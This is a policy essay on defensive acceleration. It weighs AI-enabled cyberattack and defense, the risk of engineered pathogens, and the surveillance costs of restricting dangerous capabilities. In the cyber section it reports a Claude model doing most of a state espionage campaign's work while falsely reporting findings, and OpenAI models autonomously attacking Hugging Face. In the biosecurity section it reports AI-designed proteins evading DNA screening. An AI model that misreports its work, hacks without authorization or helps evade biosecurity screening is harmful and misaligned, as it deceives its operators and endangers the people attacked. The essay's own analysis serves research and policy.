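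Buterin responded with two stopgaps. The milder one is legal liability for harm. If that isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them from running unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The approval would apply to every chip or to none, so nobody could exempt a favored army or shut down a single rival.

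Any one of the three bodies could stop all the world's industrial AI chips by refusing to sign. That would be a remarkable power for a program that distrusts central authorities to grant. The all-or-nothing rule prevents the bodies from singling anyone out, but they could still make demands of everyone at once.

The pause would also be short. Buterin expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do five years later. Even if a two-year pause delayed that by the full two years, defenders would have about seven years after the capability first appeared. That may be enough time to fix a lot of software, but very little to refit most of the world's buildings.

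Protective research can also help attackers. Nielsen argues that any deep understanding of nature has both good and bad uses. Someone who learns how to make a virus safer for gene therapy also learns something about making it more dangerous. The risk is much lower for defenses that don't depend on such knowledge. An engineer can improve an air filter, for example, without studying how to make a virus deadlier. Funders who take this objection seriously should therefore favor broad, passive defenses over those that require researchers to create or model the threat.

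The hardest objection is that an adequate defense may be impossible. Differential development changes the order of inventions, which helps when a defense exists but would otherwise come too late. At a yearly risk of 9.5 percent, for example, cutting the undefended period from ten years to two lowers the total risk from about 63 percent to 18 percent. But if no adequate defense is possible, the undefended period never ends. Delaying the capability still provides valuable years of safety, but once it is widespread, the risk builds up as before. Bostrom recommended differential development, but his vulnerable world hypothesis allows for technologies that give attackers a lasting advantage, which changing the order of inventions would not remove.

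Nielsen calls the worst of these technologies "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap and easy ways to destroy civilization. If none exist, he finds d/acc very sensible. If some do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the central problem of how to avoid discovering them, since ignorance may be the only protection. People might even stay ignorant, because there are so many possible technologies that they will never invent most of them. But staying ignorant on purpose would require someone to decide which research to avoid. Like Szilard with his fellow physicists, they might find it hard to explain the decision without giving away the recipe.

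## Applying the test to software and networks

Defensive acceleration has its best chance of working in software. The owners of a program can search it for flaws before an attacker does, each version has a finite number of flaws, and a fix takes almost no effort to copy once written. Most failures are also survivable, since a firm that loses its files can restore them from a backup and fix the flaw. If better defenses can't make wide access safe in software, they are unlikely to do so in more dangerous fields.

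### What attackers can now do

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the most important steps. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding things it had not found.

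That percentage measures saved labor, not added skill. But if labor limits the attackers, a team that hands over 80 percent of its work to the model can run five times as many campaigns, and one that hands over 90 percent can run ten times as many. Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban the accounts only because the model ran on its own servers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how well they can attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. The full attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By July the two best models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

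| Model | Date | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 |
| Most capable US models | As of July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 |

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours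 and $429 for its predecessor. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold much longer.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off. The network ran automatic protection software but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. A setup error also let the models reach protected services from a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations depend on.

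The lack of a security team probably matters most, because 15 hours gives alert defenders plenty of time to notice something. The price matters less, since even a tenfold increase would bring it only to $1,680. But the models also had no human help, and AISI thinks a person steering them, or a bigger budget, could improve the results. So a carefully configured but unmonitored network is no longer safe from the best models, but nobody knows yet how well an alert team would defend it.

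The same models perform less well against some real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested them on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category.

### How far behind the open models are

Providers' controls over closed models, whose weights stay private, restrict access to a capability only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated networks, where AISI had fewer tests and considers its evidence weaker.

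At the current pace, being a few months behind makes a large difference. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the best can reliably complete tasks just over half to about a third as long.

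How far open models lag depends on the skill being tested, as the results for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), assessed the model in July, just before the planned release of its weights. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, which placed it between two Claude models that were about five and three months old. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

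Both results are preliminary, but they suggest that open models were close behind at attacking small, poorly defended networks and far behind at the most expert work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model should match it between March and June 2027. However, AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April. Attackers may also care more about price than about having the best model. A long run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and would cost an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

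These changes took a while to show up in real attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on September 22 that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Open weights are therefore already helping attackers, mainly by making familiar attacks cheaper, and the illegal resale shows that attackers can get access to hosted models too.

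### What defenders have done with the same tools

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, and they patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Google's Big Sleep project had already used AI to catch a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a very common database program, and the developers fixed it before it reached users.

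Comparing attack with defense requires a direct contest, and *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) reports 23 of them. In each 15-minute match, two teams of AI agents received identical vulnerable machines and had to defend their own while attacking the other team's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Outcome | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attackers got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
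| Defenders patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defenders patched a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defenders did both and kept the attackers out | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers only if patching one flaw counted as success. Under the stricter standards there was no significant difference. The two sides may still have differed, because the study had so few teams that it could have missed anything but a large gap. By the strictest standard, 7 teams succeeded at defense and 13 at attack. The defenders also started with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only an address. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the tool they tested, conclude that defenders should adopt such tools. The drop from 54 to 24 percent still shows how often a defender in a hurry breaks the system it is protecting.

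In April 2026, Anthropic tried a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before the public does. It did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but gave a limited group of partners access to it, with $100 million in usage credits, to secure important software. Anthropic's reason was that the software industry needed time to prepare, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

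Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. Defenders outside the group benefited from weaker models already on sale. Anthropic's business customers used one to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

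The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic withheld the details while almost none of the flaws had been patched. Security firms working with Anthropic have since reviewed 6,376 of the findings in open-source software and confirmed about 94 percent as real, so there is little doubt about the flaws themselves. It is less clear whether another model could have found them. Of Schneier's criticisms, the one about patches has held up best.

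Open weights have also helped defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models acting on their own tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. OpenAI later described the incident as "exploiting Hugging Face," so the attack seems to have partly succeeded before it was stopped. Open weights let a defender run a capable model on its own machines, without having to ask the attacker's supplier for help.

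The most durable defense would be to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument about a program that another program verifies line by line. If the proof is correct, no amount of searching will find the kind of flaw it rules out. For decades such proofs took too much labor for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 20 person-years to verify.

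In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that prevented a proof. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that this sort of automation could end the race to patch. Galois sells formal verification, but the argument is sound, though only for the properties someone chose to prove. One of the October proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't show whether the programs do what their users want.

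### Between finding a flaw and fixing it

Anthropic has also used Mythos Preview to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and companies everywhere build into their products. Openwall (2026) preserves the counts from May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer counts in November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
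| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three flaws a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived.

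The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are mistaken and some maintainers fix flaws without telling anyone. The totals are also not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed many duplicates before the November count (*About this dashboard*, 2026). But a few hundred uncounted patches would still leave a large backlog.

The DARPA contest showed that writing the fix is no longer the main difficulty. Someone still has to check that a reported flaw is real, that the patch works and that it doesn't break anything else. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Sending a fix with the report may help. The security company Trail of Bits does this for 70 open-source codebases, and maintainers have adopted fixes for 466 of the 2,036 possible bugs it reported, or 23 percent. The projects and dates differ from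 Anthropic's, so this is only weak evidence that sending fixes helps.

The delay is more dangerous when everyone searches with similar tools. VulnCheck, a security firm that examined Anthropic's records, found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, and noted that researchers using AI increasingly report the same flaws. Such overlap helps the defender in the flaw-search model, where a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. But until users have the fix, overlap means that an attacker with a comparable AI will probably find the flaws still waiting in the maintainers' queue.

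Many organizations are slow to install patches. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone call them trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and struggle with routine precautions. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and only 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

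Some of this neglect made sense for the firms while attackers had little to gain from robbing them, and customers suffer much of the harm when a firm loses their data. Murphy and Stone expect most laggards to invest only after they have been attacked. They also think catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the risk to machines that haven't installed it, because the patch reveals the flaw to attackers.

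Averages hide differences between organizations. Suppose ten large companies each suffer ten break-ins a year, and ninety small organizations each suffer one every two years, for a total of 145 a year. AI then helps the large companies cut their break-ins to two a year each, while cheaper attacks double the rate for the small ones. The total falls to 110, so defense appears to be winning, although 90 percent of the organizations are now broken into twice as often. Some of the small ones may be hospitals, where an outage can kill patients.

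David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks the imbalance comes from how organizations work. According to Martin, Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker who crashes somebody else's server loses little. A hospital can't take the same risk with an AI agent on its own network, because the agent might take down the pharmacy system while trying to protect it. The AI defenders in the 15-minute matches had the same problem.

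### How the four conditions fare

Practical defenses mostly exist for flaws in code. AI has made these flaws easier to find, and proofs may eventually eliminate whole classes of them. The attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn exploited old weaknesses whose well-known fixes had not been adopted. For attacks that deceive people, nobody has a defense as good as a proof.

Whether flaws get fixed before attackers gain the same capabilities depends on who maintains the software. Mozilla used its head start to fix hundreds of flaws within weeks. But an open model completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did, and after seven months open-source maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Much of the software that everyone shares was therefore still vulnerable when the head start ended.

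The test requires defenses to reach slow adopters, and at present they plainly do not. This is partly remedied when small organizations use a large provider's email, storage and software, because they inherit much of its security without doing anything. This arrangement also makes them more dependent on the provider, which is relevant to whether the defense gives somebody uncontrolled power.

Patches and proofs meet that last condition, but access to a hosted model does not. Anthropic chose who could defend themselves with Mythos Preview, and a company it left out had no right to appeal. Governments can also interfere. In June 2026, a United States export order led Anthropic to disable a later model everywhere. Hugging Face's use of open weights is the best evidence so far that diffusion can protect a defender from this dependence.

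Cybersecurity therefore supports defensive acceleration for organizations that can act quickly, but not yet for everyone else. Security failures are usually limited in size, so a society can survive them while slower organizations catch up. That is no longer true if one attack can simultaneously disable many hospitals or power stations that rely on the same neglected component. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) includes a warning that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

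### How to tell whether defenders are gaining

The most quoted numbers, counts of flaws found and patches issued, are poor guides to whether attackers or defenders are gaining, because they rise whenever searching improves, whichever side benefits. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, and that the NCSC's chief nevertheless expected many more incidents. Counts of attacks also mislead without the success rate. If attackers make ten times as many attempts and each is a fifth as likely to work, break-ins double even though every defense has improved.

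A better measure would record two dates for each serious flaw: when nine-tenths of the affected machines had the fix, and when attackers first used the flaw or a cheap open model could first find it. Defenders are gaining if the fix date comes first for a growing share of flaws. An assessor should calculate that share separately for large companies, hospitals, small firms and volunteer projects, and judge progress by the slowest group. The number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch is a cruder measure, but Anthropic already publishes it, and so far it is growing.

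We also lack evidence about defenders who fight back. AISI could run Zero Energy again with an AI defender on the network, give both sides the same model and budget, and penalize the defender for every hour the company's services are down. If the median cost of a break-in rose from $168 to many thousands of dollars, and stayed that high when the next generation of models arrived, defenders would have good reason to welcome wide access.

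## Applying the test to engineered pathogens

Defenders of software have two advantages that defenders against disease lack: a fix costs almost nothing to copy, and most victims recover. A contagious pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease) spreads without further help from whoever released it, while defenders have to notice it, develop a response and get that response to everyone at risk. Engineered pathogens are therefore the hardest case for spreading capabilities widely, and the clearest candidate for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability.

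### What a month's delay costs

If infections double every three days, a 30-day delay in responding allows ten doublings, so defenders face about a thousand times as many cases (2^10 = 1,024). A 60-day delay multiplies cases by about a million. Even a ten-day delay, which a few inconclusive tests and a holiday weekend could cause, multiplies them by about ten.

Vaccines could arrive too late to stop a fast-spreading virus. American and G7 plans call for a vaccine within 100 days after scientists sequence a new virus (read its genetic code). In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) compares that target with the spread of the omicron variant of Covid, which infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of its sequencing in November 2021.

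With a three-day doubling time, one case would become more than ten billion in 100 days if there were enough people to infect. Lengthening the doubling time to six days would reduce that to about 100,000. A measure that only slows transmission can therefore be very valuable, because a vaccine that arrives far too late for the faster outbreak could still stop the slower one.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found offense currently favored in biosecurity, and add that AI may tilt the balance further. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organization RAND. Its method is qualitative: it identifies broad asymmetries between attackers and defenders and describes which side each one helps. A summary, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, lists five:

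- Pathogens multiply exponentially, while vaccines and drugs need discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
- Attacks are cheap, while defenders pay billions for doses, stockpiles and staff, and have to keep paying.
- Attackers choose one agent, one place and one time, while defenders have to prepare for over 1,500 known human pathogens and any engineered ones.
- Attackers can fail and try again, while a single failure by defenders could be catastrophic.
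- Defenders have more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret.

Only the last of the five favors defense, but counting them doesn't show how much each one matters, and some of the four that favor offense are weaker than they look. An attacker who fails may infect himself or go to prison. The number of possible pathogens is a serious problem for vaccine makers but hardly matters to someone installing air filters, which don't have to match a particular germ. The defenders' one advantage is better access to tools and knowledge, and diffusion would give attackers the same access.

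Some AI developers agree that biology currently favors attackers. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology," though he thinks future technology could shift the balance toward defense.

### What AI adds for novices and experts

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading AI models score about 52 percent on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, while expert virologists score about 22 percent. But a model's answers help an amateur only if the amateur can ask the right questions and act on the replies. Researchers test this by comparing amateurs who have AI with amateurs who have only the internet.

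In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, using eight sets of biology problems that people solve at a computer. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' full benefit.

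The largest trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit from AI. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble parts of building a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

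Experts and practiced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to finish, so they overestimated both the novices and the AI. But the result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although anything from 0.7 to 2.6 times is plausible. If a 1.4-fold gain applied independently to each of five necessary steps, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold, though the trial showed no such increase.

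Real attackers would face obstacles that the participants did not. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a working laboratory, and no participant had to combine the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, the models in the trial are now well over a year old.

Most other trials have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the sample sizes, including 57 novices in the study of computer tasks. An Anthropic trial with 30 experts found no significant benefit from Claude 3, and a laboratory trial with eight people found no sign of one. But Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold gain from Claude Opus 4 on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 1.70-fold for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Bengio and colleagues describe that help as substantial compared with internet access alone.

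So AI seems to help much more with reading, planning and design than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. If so, novices may have been the wrong people to test in the trials. There are fewer partly trained people than novices, but each needs less help to become dangerous.

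Developers have also begun to change the comparison group. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's test of whether its new model helped novices with a five-hour planning exercise more than the open model Kimi K3 did. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant answer. The comparison makes sense for a company that wants to know what its own release would add, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions compound. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 20 percent, each might look acceptable beside its predecessor, but the total risk would rise about sixfold.

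### How the laboratories responded

In 2025 the leading AI companies tightened their safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices build weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology, while acknowledging it had no definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added protections when its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model triggered an internal early warning. The main safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

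By August 2026 Anthropic had gone further, withholding protein design and other research biology from general users of its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). That same week it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, so the restriction denies people something valuable.

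Such filters are dependable only on hosted models, and most specialized biological AI tools never had any. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3 percent of 375 such tools surveyed had any safeguards. Another study rated 23 percent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source.

Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report that recommends nine protective measures, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

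### Hands, failures and the shortage of villains

The laboratory trial supports an old objection to fears about amateur bioweapons, that biology takes skills people learn by practice. History supports it too. Aum Shinrikyo had a graduate-trained virologist and still failed to cause mass harm with biological weapons. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a visible rise in biological attacks.

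Skeptics can also point out that few people would want to start a pandemic. A government has little use for a weapon that spreads slowly and can't be aimed. Extremists who want concessions need a credible threat, and Esvelt notes that they would struggle to prove they had a new pandemic agent. That leaves the people Esvelt calls zealots, who are much the same as Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Esvelt guesses that there are more than a thousand of them, most incapable of original research.

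Esvelt answers the argument about skill by saying that written instructions gradually replace it. He estimates that other laboratories can reproduce a typical advance from a leading one after about a year, undergraduates and people with moderate skills after about five years, and high school students after 12 or 13. In 2022, he thought that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had enough skill to be dangerous, but that everyone was protected because nobody had yet identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic.

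The skeptics are probably right about an untrained person working alone with the AI of 2025. Their evidence is much less relevant to a trained biologist using the AI of 2028, especially since AI agents can now operate some laboratory equipment, which may reduce the need for manual skill. Most of the people who failed in the past also had no such help. And the shortage of would-be attackers is reassuring only while few of them can succeed, because a single success with a contagious pathogen might kill millions.

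### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt proposes three kinds of measures, ordered by how long each takes. *Delay* means keeping dangerous information and materials away from most people. *Detect* means finding any new outbreak while it is still small. *Defend* means preventing nearly all infections while keeping food, water, power, policing and health care going. Delay can't last forever, so its purpose is to allow time for the other two.

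For delay, Esvelt recommends a treaty, modeled on nuclear test bans, against experiments that test whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He would also make researchers liable for catastrophic outcomes and require them to carry insurance. He reasons that once such a discovery is public, nobody can make it secret again.

The defenses differ most in whether they work against an agent that nobody has seen before.

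| Defense | Cost | Readiness | Works without knowing the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Considerable for DNA companies, less with free shared software | In use but not universal | Mostly no |
| Early detection by sequencing | Tens of millions of dollars a year for major air hubs; under $1 billion for every US port of entry | Method exists; no complete network | Yes |
| Faster vaccines | Billions of dollars | Design takes a day; 100 days to a vaccine is a goal | No, except for broad-spectrum vaccines still in development |
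| Respirators for essential workers | About $10 billion for the US at an assumed $300 each | Needs better designs and stockpiles | Yes, if it is airborne |
| Air filters and germicidal light | High, because of the number of buildings | Products exist; few buildings have both | Yes, if it is airborne |

The detection costs are Esvelt's estimates from 2022, when he expected sequencing to keep getting cheaper.

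Companies that make DNA to order can screen each customer and check each order against a list of known hazards. Esvelt thinks secure and universal screening could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. Pilz and colleagues also recommend controls on DNA and laboratory equipment, because such controls can stop an attacker even after the knowledge has spread.

The obvious weakness of DNA screening is its reliance on a list of known hazards. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins could get past the screening software that DNA companies use. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, which caught most of the variants but not all. The researchers tested the variants only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The repair went quickly because a few suppliers could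 update the software for many companies at once.

More fixes will be needed after that one. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that fixed lists will not be enough once new organisms become relatively easy to design, though it considered that point well beyond the AI of the time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have already beaten the median expert on a test of evading screening. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concludes that no single measure can close the gaps left by open models and AI-designed sequences.

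Esvelt's early-warning network would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and incoming flights, and software would search for fragments that are becoming exponentially more common. Any pandemic agent has to spread exponentially, so an attacker can't evade the network by choosing an unfamiliar one. The network can detect an agent only after enough people carry it. But if cases double every three days, an alarm ten days sooner leaves about a tenth as many cases to deal with.

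**Vaccines.** Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus. The rest of the 100 days goes to testing, approval and manufacturing, and distribution takes longer still. An AI that designs vaccines faster saves very little time unless it also speeds up the later stages. There may be no vaccine for some pathogens, as there still isn't for HIV. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, OpenAI presents its Rosalind Biodefense program as a form of defensive acceleration. Such programs will help most if they work on broad-spectrum vaccines, testing and manufacturing.

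Esvelt wants to give powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask, to the about 10 percent of Americans who work in food, water, energy, policing, health care or critical manufacturing. If they can keep working safely, society keeps functioning even when everyone else has to stay home. In one of his examples, someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units of virus. A good respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six. In 2022 nobody made a model that was comfortable, reliable and safe for untrained people to take off, but Esvelt thought it would require no fundamental advances.

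Indoor germicidal lights, like air filters, protect even people who don't know there is an outbreak. Esvelt says overhead lights of a certain wavelength can remove more than 90 percent of pathogens from air and surfaces within seconds and appear to be harmless to people. They would also reduce ordinary colds and flu, so building owners have a reason to install them even if there is never an attack. Neither filters nor lights would do much against an agent that spreads by another route, such as sex or contaminated food.

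Working defenses may also discourage attacks, which is called deterrence by denial. The RAND report treats preparedness as a form of deterrence, and Esvelt thinks zealots can be deterred only by convincing them that every attack open to them would fail.

### What is missing, and how long it would take

An affordable defense is the closest to being met of the four conditions for defensive acceleration, at least against airborne agents. Detection, respirators and clean air need engineering and money more than scientific breakthroughs. But Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against AI-enabled threats, and nobody has tried the whole combination against a severe outbreak. The case is much weaker for agents that spread in other ways.

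The defenses would not be in place if an attack came today. Esvelt proposed that governments require built-in screening on all DNA-making machines two years after a free screening system becomes available. A law passed in 2027 on that schedule could take full effect around 2029. A sequencing network for major airports might take about as long, since it costs so little. Respirators still need a good design, testing and mass production, so a large stockpile seems realistic in the early 2030s. Buildings will take longest. Refitting 5 percent of them a year would take 20 years, though hospitals, schools and transport hubs could come first.

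Those dates depend on steady funding, and the American record gives little reason to expect it. CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes how White House interest in leading on biosecurity has repeatedly surged and collapsed over nearly 30 years and six administrations. Stockpiles and sequencing networks bought after one scare are no use if the government lets them lapse before the next.

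Clean air can protect slow adopters because it protects everyone in the room. Vaccines and respirators have to reach people one at a time, and some will refuse them. Poor countries may have to wait years for all of these defenses, and an outbreak that starts in an unprotected country can cross borders.

Most of these defenses do well on the last condition, that they give nobody uncontrolled power. A filter can't single out a dissident, and testing pooled airport sewage shows which pathogens are circulating but not who has them. Screening gives DNA companies power over researchers, but cryptography can let the companies check an order without reading it, and the law can give rejected customers a right to appeal. Having no defenses ready would threaten freedom more, since governments would then probably turn to curfews, travel bans and compulsory tracking.

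Open AI models are likely to improve faster than buildings do. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gives people with moderate training serious help toward a pandemic weapon in 2027, an open model might do the same in 2028, before even the quick defenses are complete. Better defense can't yet make wide access to such capabilities safe, and probably won't before the 2030s.

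## Counting what restriction costs in freedom

Until better defenses are ready, a society may have to keep a few capabilities away from most people. Those who still have the capabilities could use them to rule everyone else, and those who enforce the restriction need ways to watch people, search them and switch off their tools. By the standard of non-domination, both groups' power can reduce people's freedom even if nobody abuses it. How much it does so depends on how well others can check that power.

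### The price of a freedom tag

Bostrom thinks civilization would need much stronger global governance, and policing that reliably stops attackers before they act, to survive most black balls. His example of such policing is the "freedom tag," which Buterin wants to avoid. Everyone wears this recording device around the neck, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the video goes to a "freedom officer," who can question the wearer or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most rooms and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and machines and people monitor the officers.

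Bostrom calculates that the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 percent of its GDP if the tag cost about $140 per person a year, or about $1.1 trillion for eight billion people. The system might even save money, because less crime would mean less spending on police, courts and prisons.

This sum leaves out freedom, as Bostrom knows. He writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because they are widely known, and asks readers not to conclude that he thinks the objections are weak. He mentions that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, leave people who live unusually with nowhere to hide from an intolerant majority, and make everyone guarded and bland. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these harms.

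The missing costs could be large. Bostrom expects that the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after attackers had destroyed a few great cities. If one person in a million is a plotter, this policy would imprison 800,000 innocent people worldwide.

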